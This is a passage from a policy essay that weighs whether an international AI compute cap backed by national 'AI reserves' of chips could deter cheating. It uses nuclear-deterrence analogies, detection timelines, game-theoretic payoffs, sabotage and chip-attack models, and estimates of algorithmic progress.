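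Not all of the nuclear proposals concerned weapons. The plants in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* would have generated electricity, and Kahn's mobilization base was industry that could expand quickly. If AI is an industrial capability, Kahn's proposal is a better model for an AI reserve than Schell's, because Schell's depends on a clear difference between having the weapon and having the factory. For AI, the factory and the product run on the same chips and differ in which program is run and for how many weeks.

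### Overhang

A country that returns its stored nuclear components to service regains roughly the arsenal it gave up, whereas an AI reserve could give its owner much more capability than it started with. Overhang is unused capacity that builds up under a restriction and produces a sudden jump in capability when the restriction ends.

If a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP collapsed and a company with 100,000 chips immediately trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest training run would grow 500-fold in 145 days. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a 500-fold increase would normally take nearly four years. If algorithms had also become ten times more efficient under the cap, the jump would be equivalent to a 5,000-fold increase in computation. Researchers would have had no chance to find problems in the intermediate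 models.

The cap would still have delayed larger runs. Five years of uninterrupted growth at the same rate would have increased the largest run more than 3,000-fold, compared with 500-fold after the release. The danger is that society would get that increase all at once, probably during a crisis, because a crisis is the most likely reason for the agreement to fail.

The jump may well be smaller, for two reasons. A run of unprecedented size needs software and engineers that have worked at that scale, and under a cap nobody would have tried it for years. Companies also don't always use all the computation they have. OpenAI gave GPT-5 less training computation than GPT-4.5, partly because, according to Epoch AI, a larger run would have taken longer and OpenAI was under market pressure. Historical evidence is little help in estimating the jump. The United States built warships very quickly after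 the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had lapsed, but it was fighting a world war and would have built a great many anyway.

How the parties treat their chips also affects the size of the jump. Destroying the chips removes the hardware overhang but leaves whatever researchers have learned in the meantime. Sealed storage keeps the hardware overhang at its original size, or lets it shrink as the chips become obsolete. Keeping the chips in permitted use is the cheapest way to maintain a reserve, but the overhang is likely to grow fastest because owners have every reason to buy more chips as demand grows. The production limits in MIRI's draft would restrain this growth if the United States and China could agree on how many chips the world needed.

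## Whether an AI reserve would deter cheating

With an AI reserve, a government that caught a rival training above the cap would respond by doing the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is probably the closest published analysis. Gan, an economist, examines whether the United States and China could deter each other by being ready to restart advanced AI development, in a scenario where they pause it together from 2035 to 2040. Most of the model's inputs are invented or borrowed from the scenario, so its dates are only illustrative. The model is more useful for testing which of Schell's premises still hold when the banned thing is a computer program.

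### Noticing a forbidden run

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors would mainly have to find the chips and then check that nobody was using the known ones for a large training run.

Inspectors could do part of the second job by sampling. A device at the edge of a data centre would record a fingerprint of everything the chips send out, and inspectors would later pick some outputs at random and repeat the calculations in a sealed room on site. If n checks find nothing wrong, inspectors can be 95 per cent sure that less than 3/n of the work is forbidden, so 300 clean checks put the limit at 1 per cent. At the end of 2025, 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power equalled about 200,000 H100s, enough for a very large run. With 10,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.03 per cent, or about 6,000 H100s. Sampling works best for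 models that answer separate requests. It is harder to apply to training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, and inspectors can't use it to find data centres they don't know about.

Getting access may be harder than designing the checks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. Both could keep training, and each would get warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks both might want this if they doubted that a small lead would last and expected the burden of an emergency effort to catch up to outweigh the benefits of secrecy. A state that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to warn its rival. Monitoring is therefore easiest to negotiate when a lead is worth little, which is also when governments have the least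 need to deter cheating.

Inspection conflicts with secrecy here too. Records that prove compliance could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. Daley expects that if the country restricts those records, politicians who dislike the agreement will use the remaining doubt to demand more access. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

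A reserve might make this problem slightly easier. It deters only if rivals know about it, so a government would have a reason to reveal how quickly it could bring the reserve into use, though it would still want to hide the bottlenecks from saboteurs.

Critics of AI deterrence doubt that governments can observe a rival's progress towards superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of that progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that took much less infrastructure to develop than leading American ones, and senior US officials said it had surprised them. American analysts could also overestimate China's progress if they saw it stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and concluded that it was surging ahead.

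This is a stronger objection to deterrence without a treaty than to a compute cap. Under a cap, inspectors only have to establish whether someone used more computation than the agreement allows, which they can do without knowing how capable the model is. But a country that found a much better algorithm could gain a large advantage without breaking the cap, and the others would have no violation to respond to. Daley adds that a limit on training doesn't cover the new abilities some models gain by computing for longer when they answer a question.

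Daley writes that if inspectors detect a run only after the violator has finished and copied the model, they have provided "information, not a warning". The other governments can still train their own model, but they can no longer stop the first one.

### How long the lead would last

Suppose two states have 100,000 H100s each, and one secretly starts a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 145 days. The other notices after 60 days, spends 30 deciding and then starts the same run. In the formula for the window of advantage,

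W = 60 + 30 + 145 − 145 = 90 days

If the responder can use 200,000 chips, its run takes about 72 days and the lead falls to a little over 17 days. With about 264,000 chips it would finish on the same day as the violator. (As before, the figures assume that chips work together perfectly at any scale.)

As with warheads, the stronger state could be the one that cheats. With 200,000 chips against 100,000, it would have a lead of about 162 days. The responder could shorten that lead by using an ally's chips, which would not make either ally a greater threat on its own. But training one model across distant data centres is harder than training it in one place, and the allies would first have to agree on who would control the model.

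A large power would have much more time to respond to a weaker violator. Scher and colleagues think that a US–Chinese pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next closest country caught up. If that country had 20,000 chips, its run would take about two years. A large power that noticed after 60 days could finish its own run about 16 months before the violator did. It would also have plenty of time to stop the weaker country, and might prefer to do that instead.

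If the reserves are equal, their size doesn't affect the violator's lead, which is 90 days either way, but it determines whether the others can stop the run before it finishes. With 100,000 chips on each side, the others reach a decision on day 90 and have 55 days left to stop the violator. With a million chips on each side, the run finishes after about 14 days, more than six weeks before anyone notices, so the others can only match the violator or punish it.

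A cap on training alone may weaken even while everyone obeys it, because owners can keep buying chips. Gan assumes that chips accumulate during the pause and that computing power doubles every six months. After one doubling, a violator with 200,000 chips would finish training in 72 days, before the others had decided what to do. An agreement that let owners keep buying chips would need faster inspections every year, or limits on chip production.

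The 30 days allowed for the decision may also be too short. According to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Some senior American officials still didn't believe, or didn't want to believe, that their country had lost its nuclear monopoly, and colleagues had to show them more intelligence. Records of how chips had been used would be easier to dispute than radioactive samples.

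The calculation also assumes that the violator stops after one model. The violator finishes that model on day 145, and the responder matches it on day 235. In those 90 days, the violator may have used its model to develop a better one. How much this adds to its lead depends on when it happens. Gan's scenario runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. By Gan's equations, about 4 per cent of this progress happens in the first three months and about half in the last three. A 90-day lead is therefore a minor advantage near the start but could separate two very different kinds of AI near the end.

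### What a lead would be worth

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang treat sole possession of superintelligence as a way to achieve dominance. AI Frontiers summarises the possible means as AI-enabled cyberattacks, far better missile defences and other new weapons, which together would give one country what the three writers call a strategic monopoly. If they are right, a lead of 17 days might be enough to gain one. A violator that could disable its rival's forces could also disable the data centres the rival was using to catch up, so it would have little reason to fear a reserve.

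In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, argued that no lead in AI would let a country fully impose its will on a rival that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. To prevent retaliation, AI would have to find and destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut its leaders off from them, or stop the missiles in flight.

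Submarines show how demanding the first of these is. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose AI gave an attacker a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines at sea. The chance of destroying all ten would be

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

which leaves a 40 per cent chance of retaliation by at least one. The chances may not be independent, since a single breakthrough could expose every submarine, but the attacker could not test that on the real target before starting a nuclear war. The Modern War Institute article adds that AI would help those who hide weapons as well as those who hunt them, for instance by running convincing decoys, so a decisive lead might be brief and hard to recognise.

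Winter-Levy accepts an exception. If AI improves faster than other states can adapt, they may be vulnerable for a time. They may not know it, because a rival could get much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects without building anything visible. Even then, armed forces are slow to adopt new technology, and they would be especially careful with a plan that had to work perfectly the first time.

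The second position is more convincing when one nuclear power leads another by about 90 days. Within three months, the violator would have to finish its model, find a way to disarm its rival, build whatever that required and trust it completely. A much more capable AI might shorten these steps. But nuclear retaliation is a poor response to smaller uses of a lead, such as stealing secrets or damaging a rival's economy, and most countries have no nuclear weapons. An AI reserve would therefore work best if countries kept their nuclear arsenals, which Schell wanted to abolish.

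Gan's model counts a country as having lost its position once its rival overtakes it, but the rival's lead may be temporary. In one run, the follower starts cheating at the beginning of a 36-month pause while the leader waits the pause out. The follower gets ahead, but the leader restarts with more computing power and still reaches the most advanced AI first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore gives the follower a lasting benefit only if it can use its lead before then.

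### Whether matching is a believable threat

A second nuclear arsenal may restore a balance because warheads do nothing until somebody fires them. But the owner of an advanced AI model may be unable to control it, so training another one could add a second danger instead of cancelling the first. If each training run carried an independent 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, two runs would carry a 36 per cent risk. A government hurrying to catch up would probably also take less care.

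The responder then has to decide whether matching the violator is better than yielding to it. Gan gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for controlling the outcome, which the two would share equally in a race. Catastrophe destroys both values. Its probability is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Once the responder has caught the violator, its choices are worth

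restart: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

wait: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The violator's rival restarts, so its threat to do so is credible. If the risk of a two-sided race were above about 53 per cent, with the other figures unchanged, the rival would do better to wait, and the violator could expect it to give in.

The violator's own fear of catastrophe could also deter cheating. An unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 (0.8 × 5 − 0.8), while mutual restraint is worth 2.5. If the violator thought a lone run carried more than a 34 per cent risk of catastrophe, cheating would be worse than keeping the agreement even if nobody responded. Two states that both believed this would not need a reserve to deter each other.

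| | Responder puts the risk of a race below 53% | Responder puts the risk of a race above 53% |
|---|---|---|
| Violator puts the risk of a lone run below 34% | Threat needed and believable | Threat needed but not believable |
| Violator puts the risk of a lone run above 34% | Threat not needed | Threat not needed |

A reserve therefore matters most when governments disagree about the danger of AI, or when they fear a rival's dominance more than they fear AI. But disagreement can also keep a reserve from deterring cheating. When a cautious state faces a reckless one, the cautious state most needs the threat of using its reserve but is least likely to carry it out. The reckless state can see this just by reading its rival's public statements about AI risk.

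When rivals fear each other's dominance more, the threat to restart is more believable, but the temptation to cheat is also greater. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, the responder would restart at any risk below 72 per cent. The violator would also value control more, so its gain from an unanswered breakout over mutual restraint would triple, from 0.7 to 2.1.

In Gan's results at other levels of risk, the agreement is workable only briefly. In the scenario the model is based on, a race at the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk. The leader would rather wait than restart, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to restart to be credible, and an agreement that both sides consider worth its cost is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, a race carries only a 28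 per cent risk and the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation gains each country so little that the monitoring stops being worth its cost almost immediately. These periods would change with different assumptions about costs and values, but AI can plausibly be too dangerous for the threat to be credible or too safe for the agreement to be worth much.

Even a credible threat to match a violation may not deter a state that isn't trying to get ahead of its rivals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the developer gets most of the benefit of more capable AI while everyone shares the risk. A government that wanted new medicines or faster economic growth would keep much of that benefit after others had trained similar models, so its loss L in the earlier condition for deterrence could be small or even negative. Matching is a better deterrent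 to a state that wants a monopoly.

In Gan's model, a potential violator needs less foresight to be deterred than in the nuclear case. With the original payoffs, it is deterred if it thinks the other side has a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time. But a state that cheated anyway would escape timely detection 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example is willing to pay for.

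### Keeping everyone years from danger

A proposal published in September 2026 would keep everyone two to three years away from dangerous AI, the opposite of a reserve that could be used quickly. It defines dangerous AI as a model that can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack. The proposal is modelled on the Iran deal's one-year breakout time, but adds a safety margin because AI progress is hard to predict. If a breakout time estimated at three years turned out to be one, governments would still have time to react.

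The agreement could lengthen breakout time by requiring the deletion of the most capable models' weights, limiting how many chips anyone could hold and banning research into more efficient training. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authorities would tighten the other limits to compensate. Deleting weights has a limited effect because a violator could start from the best downloadable model, and according to the proposal, such models are only six to eight months behind the leading private ones.

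This conflicts with an AI reserve, because chips that would let a government match a violator in 145 days would also let it break out in 145 days. If 100,000 H100s take 145 days to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, making the run last two and a half years would require limiting each side to about 16,000. With equal reserves, the violator's lead would still be 90 days. But smaller reserves make hidden chips much more valuable, as the next table shows for a violator with 16,000 of them on top of its reserve.

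| Declared chips on each side | Violator's run | Time left to stop it after the decision | Violator's lead if the others match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 125 days | 35 days | 110 days |
| 16,000 | 453 days | 363 days | 543 days |

The slower arrangement gives other governments nearly a year to stop the run instead of 35 days. If they fail, though, the violator keeps its lead for about eighteen months, because the limits that slowed it down also slow everyone else's reply. The slower arrangement therefore suits governments that intend to stop a violator, but those that expect only to match it are better off with the faster one. Someone who thinks a second superintelligence would make matters worse should also prefer the slower arrangement, since they would see no value in a quick reply.

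The figures count only chips, so they make the slow version look slightly better than it is. A violator with better algorithms could finish much sooner than 453 days, and its rivals might not know.

### Sanctions and sabotage

Governments could respond to cheating without training an AI of their own. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans among the first steps, and Daley suggests extra inspections or suspending a violator's access to the other side's market. These measures increase what the violator loses without shortening its lead. They wouldn't stop a run already under way, and cutting off chip exports would take years to have its full effect and would have less effect on a country that made its own chips. But these measures don't risk creating a second dangerous AI, so the threat to use them is more credible. A government can also impose them on incomplete evidence and lift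 them if it turns out to be wrong.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a more forceful response, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance expects rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, for example with cyberattacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

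The threat of sabotage has one large advantage over the threat to match. A government that believes superintelligence would be ruinous has a strong reason to stop a rival's project and very little reason to build its own. The cautious state in the table above could therefore believably threaten sabotage, even though it could not believably threaten to match, and it would not need a large stock of chips.

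Sabotage, however, would have to succeed before the training run finished. With 100,000 chips on each side, a saboteur has 55 days after the decision, and with a million it has none. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out further conditions. Governments need red lines that they can communicate and monitor, the ability to disrupt a project, perhaps more than once, and the will to do it. AI companies also need enough security to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, but not so much that rival states can't see or disrupt their work. Deliberately keeping security at that level would be difficult, and a company that had just suffered a theft would not want to.

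The main concern in AI Frontiers is that a government unsure how close its rival is may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Each side also knows that the other might strike first, which gives both a reason to attack early. Mazarr, by then at RAND, and two other analysts examined MAIM and identified other problems.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already understand the threat and believe in it. The threat would also probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project looks like. But the paper doesn't treat these objections as conclusive, because a race without deterrence also risks escalation, and deterrence that slowed development would leave more time to solve technical safety problems.

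A compute cap would answer some of the criticism by providing the agreed red line, and inspectors could produce evidence before anyone attacked. A state that sabotaged a data centre after a proven violation would also be less likely to start a wider conflict than one acting on a spy's guess. But it would still have to decide what to hit. According to AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments spare data centres that only run consumer services. The chips in an AI reserve would run such services until their owner diverted them, and other customers might still be using the rest of the building.

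## Whether an AI reserve would lead to a race

Sanctions and sabotage are responses to cheating, but Schelling feared a race between governments that had both kept an agreement. A supporter of AI reserves might reply that balanced reserves leave neither side much to gain by going first. But governments could balance reserves by several measures, and making them equal on one can widen the gap on another.

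### What would have to be equal

Suppose states X and Y each declare 100,000 chips. X's are H100s. Y's are newer, and each does the work of two and a half H100s, about the average for the AI chips that the American company Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, going by Epoch AI's figures. X keeps its fast network cables on site, while Y has to fetch and install them. X has also found better training methods and can get the same model from a ninth of the computation. (Apart from the speed of the chips, the differences are invented.)

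| | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Computing power in H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Days before a run can begin | 5 | 60 |
| Days to train a model as good as one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods | 16 | 58 |
| Total days from decision to model | 21 | 118 |

The two states have the same number of chips and Y has much more computing power, but X would finish 97 days sooner. A treaty could adjust for Y's faster chips by letting Y keep only 40,000 of them. Both reserves would then have the computing power of 100,000 H100s, but Y's run would take 145 days instead of 58, and X's lead would grow to 184 days.

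Equal restart time is closer to what governments worry about. Inspectors could measure how long the cabling takes, but to estimate the rest of the restart time they would need to know each country's best training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. Equal expected capability would be even better, but developers can't reliably predict what a training run far larger than any before it will produce. Negotiators would probably settle for equal computing power because they can check it, even though it poorly predicts which country would finish first.

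### Hidden gains in algorithms

X would gain its ninefold advantage if it secretly improved its algorithms threefold a year for two years while Y made no improvements. Threefold is towards the low end of current estimates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly two- to sixfold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three more estimates between three- and fourfold, one of them a guess by Amodei.

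Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, but its results range from no progress to fiftyfold depending on which family of models it used. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold and gives an 80 per cent chance that the figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches sixtyfold by weighting its estimates for different levels of capability, though the median of those estimates is sixteenfold.

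The next table shows what each rate would mean after two years if only one state improved and both had 100,000 H100s.

| Gain per year | Gap after two years | Time the improved state needs for a run that takes its rival 145 days | Time its rival needs to match a full 145-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 36 days | 1.6 years |
| 3× | 9× | 16 days | 3.6 years |
| 6× | 36× | 4 days | 14 years |
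| 10× | 100× | 35 hours | 40 years |
| 60× | 3,600× | 58 minutes | 1,400 years |

At threefold, X could finish before inspectors noticed, if they need 60 days to do so. With the 30-day decision time used earlier, its lead would be 219 days, and even at sixtyfold it would be only 235 days. The rate matters more if X keeps the chips running for the full 145 days and gets a much better model. The largest figures in the last column aren't realistic, since Y would find or steal the same methods long before then.

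The rates also overstate the gap that would open between two states. They describe progress across a whole field, but much of that progress becomes public, and only what one side keeps secret adds to the gap. If each year's threefold gain were split into two equal factors, one public and one secret, the gap after two years would be threefold instead of ninefold. Some of the gain also comes from distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI notes that this reduces the compute needed for an existing capability but doesn't take anyone beyond it. The highest estimates measure how little compute later developers need to catch up, so they probably include a good deal of distillation.

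A cap on experiments might slow progress further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck, because AI companies use a large share of their chips for them. The evidence on how much a cap would help is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models and estimated how much compute the original researchers had needed to develop each one. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of them. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/250 of the level at which a run would need approval under MIRI's draft treaty. The draft also allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so a small team could have made many of these discoveries on chips that inspectors wouldn't see.

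Barnett counted only the published experiments, however, not failed attempts or most of the later work needed to show that an idea still works in large models. The computation used per innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might slow research noticeably. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, which seems right for the past decade but less certain for the next few years.

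According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the largest advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the move from an older kind of network to the transformer. The benefit of that move grew with the size of the training run, from about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. These experiments were small, and the estimates for modern models extrapolate far beyond them. If the pattern holds, a state confined to small runs would gain less from each new idea and would often fail to recognise the best ones.

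A compute cap slows hidden progress on algorithms whose gains depend on scale, but it could make a restart more surprising. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and increases it a thousandfold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could see part of that trend but couldn't test whether it continued above the cap. One side might discover that it had an enormous advantage only after both had started training again.

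AI researchers could also make up for some of the missing experiments by thinking harder about each one. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests this with two models, using data from AI companies. Research effort substitutes well for computation in the first model but hardly at all in the second, which allows for the growing size of leading-edge experiments. A treaty could ban the research as well, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such a ban. But inspectors would find it much harder to detect a dozen people working on an idea than to detect a data centre.

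### What could start a race

In the two-state game, restraint lasted only if each side trusted the other enough to forgo what it could gain by rebuilding alone. With AI, that gain may be hard to limit. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country has a secure second-strike force, but that AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau. This makes it hard to say where two AI rivals would stop, whereas two nuclear rivals can stop once each is able to retaliate.

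False alarms could start a race without anyone cheating. Suppose inspectors check 100 data centres each month, and each check has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly indicating a forbidden run. The chance of at least one false alarm in a month is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

If a real violation occurs once every hundred months, about one alarm in a hundred will be genuine. An independent second check with the same error rate would reduce false alarms to about one every eight years, and roughly half of the confirmed alarms would then be genuine. But the second check would take more time, and a government that already distrusted its rival might not wait for the result.

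Much of the permitted work in a data centre would also look like preparation for a restart. An owner might replace network cables because they were faulty, or bring scattered chips together to save electricity. Engineers who train many small models below the cap get practice for training a large one. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the American research institute CSIS, predicts that China will gather its chips into clusters of 100,000 or more and conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses. This would make sense for a country with fewer chips than its rival, but under a cap, American analysts could easily mistake it for the first stage of a restart.

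A rival's new chips could cause the same alarm even if it bought them openly. Broadcom's shipments of AI chips rose by about 65 per cent in one quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is twenty times the reserve in the examples above. If one side's companies bought that much for ordinary business, the other side would want to keep up, and both reserves would grow, leaving less time to stop a forbidden run. Companies might even start the race themselves. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private firms do most AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. If a company broke the cap on its own, a rival government might not believe that it had acted alone.

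The last trigger is a crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Both governments would fear losing their supply of new chips. They would also want to take over data centres for intelligence work and cyber defence. A cap on training would allow this, but from outside it would look very much like a restart.

However, AI gives governments less reason to hurry in a short crisis than warheads do. A country could use a warhead on the day its technicians finished it. A training run started on the first day of a crisis would take 145 days, and the armed forces would then have to learn to use the model. A two-week confrontation would probably be over before then. Schelling's race is therefore less likely to start in a short crisis, unless the reserves are so large that a run takes only days. A long period of growing suspicion is more dangerous, because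 a government could plausibly expect to finish a model before the dispute ended.

### States without a reserve

Most governments couldn't match a violator, but they could buy 100,000 H100s for about $3 billion, which is much easier than building a nuclear weapons complex. If several countries did so, each existing holder would have more rivals to watch, as in the "wildfire" that Roberts feared. Limits on chip production could prevent this, but excluded countries would see the limits as protecting the holders' privileges.

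A country could also wait for algorithms to improve. If algorithms improved threefold each year and the improvements became public, then after two years a country with 20,000 H100s could train in 81 days a model that would originally have taken it about two years. Without anyone buying more chips, an agreement that began with two serious competitors might then have a dozen.

A country could protect an ally with AI more easily than with nuclear weapons in one respect, because once it had trained a model, it could give the ally remote access at little cost, without handing over the weights. But it could also withdraw that access, and it would have nothing to share until its own training run finished. An ally that expected to need help in the first few weeks would still have reason to buy its own chips.

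Some countries couldn't compete in a race to build reserves and might prefer to slow everyone else down. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI projects, because it can't otherwise compete. Even a perfect balance between American and Chinese reserves wouldn't reassure Russia, because it would fear both.

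### Attacks on the chips

A nuclear reserve fails if an attacker destroys one necessary site, but chips are more interchangeable. If an attack destroys half of a country's data centres, the rest can still train an AI model, though more slowly, provided enough of them are close together or well connected. An attacker therefore gains less by striking first, and one analyst has modelled how much less.

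The model works in four steps:

1. It sets the capability that the attacker wants to prevent, measured as effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. It projects American and Chinese computing power. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's total and falls to 9 per cent by the time of the attack.
3. It links progress in algorithms to computing power, because researchers need chips for experiments.
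4. It removes between 50 and 90 per cent of one country's computing power, sometimes together with the factories that make new chips, and compares the date at which the country reaches the target with and without the attack.

Destroying only the largest data centres causes very little delay, because the country installs more computing power each year than the year before. Attacking the chip factories causes a delay nearly ten times as long at its peak, but only if the attack comes early, because by the time anyone has seen a dangerous model, its developers already have most of the chips they need. Attacking both keeps the delay substantial for longer, and destroying 90 per cent of new computing power every month lengthens it further. In all of these scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by no more than three years. Overall, the analyst estimates a delay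 of one to five years, which would require hitting several dozen sites on the territory of a nuclear power.

The attacked government could also commandeer the surviving chips for its leading developer. Suppose a country has a million H100s, of which that developer uses 100,000. An attack destroys 90 per cent of the total, and the government gives the developer 90 per cent of what remains. The developer then has 90,000 chips, and a run that would have taken 145 days takes 161. In the model, concentrating chips in this way nearly cancels the effect of an attack on both data centres and factories. After a lighter attack on the factories alone, it could leave the leading developer with more computing power than it would have had without the attack.

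The results assume that the country keeps funding and building data centres while a rival bombs them. Investors might refuse to fund them, which would lengthen the delay. The model also leaves out attacks on engineers, software and power supplies, and its results are at least as uncertain as the forecasts it uses.

Its finding is a good argument against relying on air strikes to enforce a permanent ban. It is less reassuring about pre-emption, because a state that attacks to win a race only needs to delay its rival. In the example of two states with 100,000 chips each, a violator that isn't attacked has a lead of 90 days. If it also attacks and delays the responder by a year, its lead becomes 455 days. A delay too short to enforce a permanent ban could therefore be very attractive to a violator, unless the prospect of retaliation deters it.

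An agreement could also make the damage from an attack last longer. Countries in the model recover quickly because their stock of chips keeps growing. If that stock doubled every year, a country that lost 90 per cent of it would regain its original stock in about 11 months. Under a treaty that allowed only enough production to replace chips every four years, recovery would take the full four years. Limits on production make a breakout slower and inspection easier, but they give each side more reason to fear a first strike.

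The model's two countries are also very unequal. China would have to destroy many more sites than the United States would, its forces are less able to strike across an ocean, and an attack would damage its own supply of imported chips. It would therefore have little hope of winning by attacking first, but good reason to fear a first strike by the United States.

### Reserves that might calm a race

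The designs below start from the earlier case, in which each side has 100,000 H100s and takes 60 days to notice a forbidden run and 30 more to decide on a response. This gives the violator a 90-day lead, and others have 55 days to stop it.

| Design | Window of advantage | Vulnerability | Risk from the AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reserve | Unchanged between declared reserves, much longer if someone has hidden chips | Fewer chips to destroy, unless they are widely spread | Lower, because there is more time to stop a run |
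| Slow and visible restart | Shorter, unless the violator has a hidden cluster | Attackers can target whatever equipment a restart needs | Lower, for the same reason |
| Joint custody | Short after an open seizure, but long if the violator can block the reply | A stolen code or hacked switch could disable everything | Lower, because nobody can start alone |
| Parts held apart | Shorter if the parts are physical, unchanged if they are software | The loss of one depot could disable the reserve | Slightly lower |
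| Plants spread among states | Little more than the time taken to decide | An attacker has to strike in several countries | High if several hosts start training |
| Pre-agreed joint restart | Shorter for countries that pool their chips | A single project is an obvious target | Lower than with several replies, higher than with none |
| No reserve | Perhaps years, because nobody can reply quickly | Hardly anything to attack | Lowest while the ban holds |

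Keeping the fast network cables in a sealed depot could slow a restart. Suppose installing them takes 60 days, so that a violator needs 205 days in all, and inspectors notice after five. The others decide how to respond by day 35, which leaves 170 days to stop the violator. If they only match it, its lead is 35 days instead of 90. But a violator with 100,000 chips in a secret data centre doesn't need the depot. It finishes after 145 days, while the others notice on day 60, decide on day 90 and need another 205 days. Its lead is then 150 days, partly because the depot rule also slows the others' response.

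Holding other parts of the reserve separately has much the same effect, but only if nobody can copy them. Storing model weights in another country achieves nothing if an engineer has a second copy. Separating physical parts creates the same problem as in the nuclear chain, where every necessary site has to survive.

With joint custody, large training runs might require codes from both American and Chinese inspectors, so neither country could use its declared chips by surprise. But if China built a secret cluster and then refused its code, the United States could not use its own reserve when it needed to. A third party could hold spare codes and release them after a confirmed violation, if both countries trusted its judgment.

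An AI version of the 1946 balance of plants might put half of each country's reserve on the other's territory. If one country seized the 50,000 foreign chips it hosted, it would have 100,000 and so would its rival. The seizure would be obvious at once, so the first country's lead would be about the 30 days its rival took to decide. Neither side could bomb the other's data centres without destroying many of its own chips. However, each government would be giving its main rival physical access to its best hardware and the opportunity to tamper with it.

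A joint restart agreed in advance resembles Schelling's controlled rearmament. Five countries with 20,000 H100s each would be 670 days behind a violator with 100,000 if they acted separately, but 90 days behind if they acted together and could connect their chips efficiently. At the 20 per cent risk of catastrophe per run assumed earlier, the violator's run and one joint run would carry a combined risk of 36 per cent, compared with 74 per cent if all five countries trained separately. A country that wanted advanced AI anyway could still be tempted to raise a false alarm, because a convincing one would give it access to the joint project.

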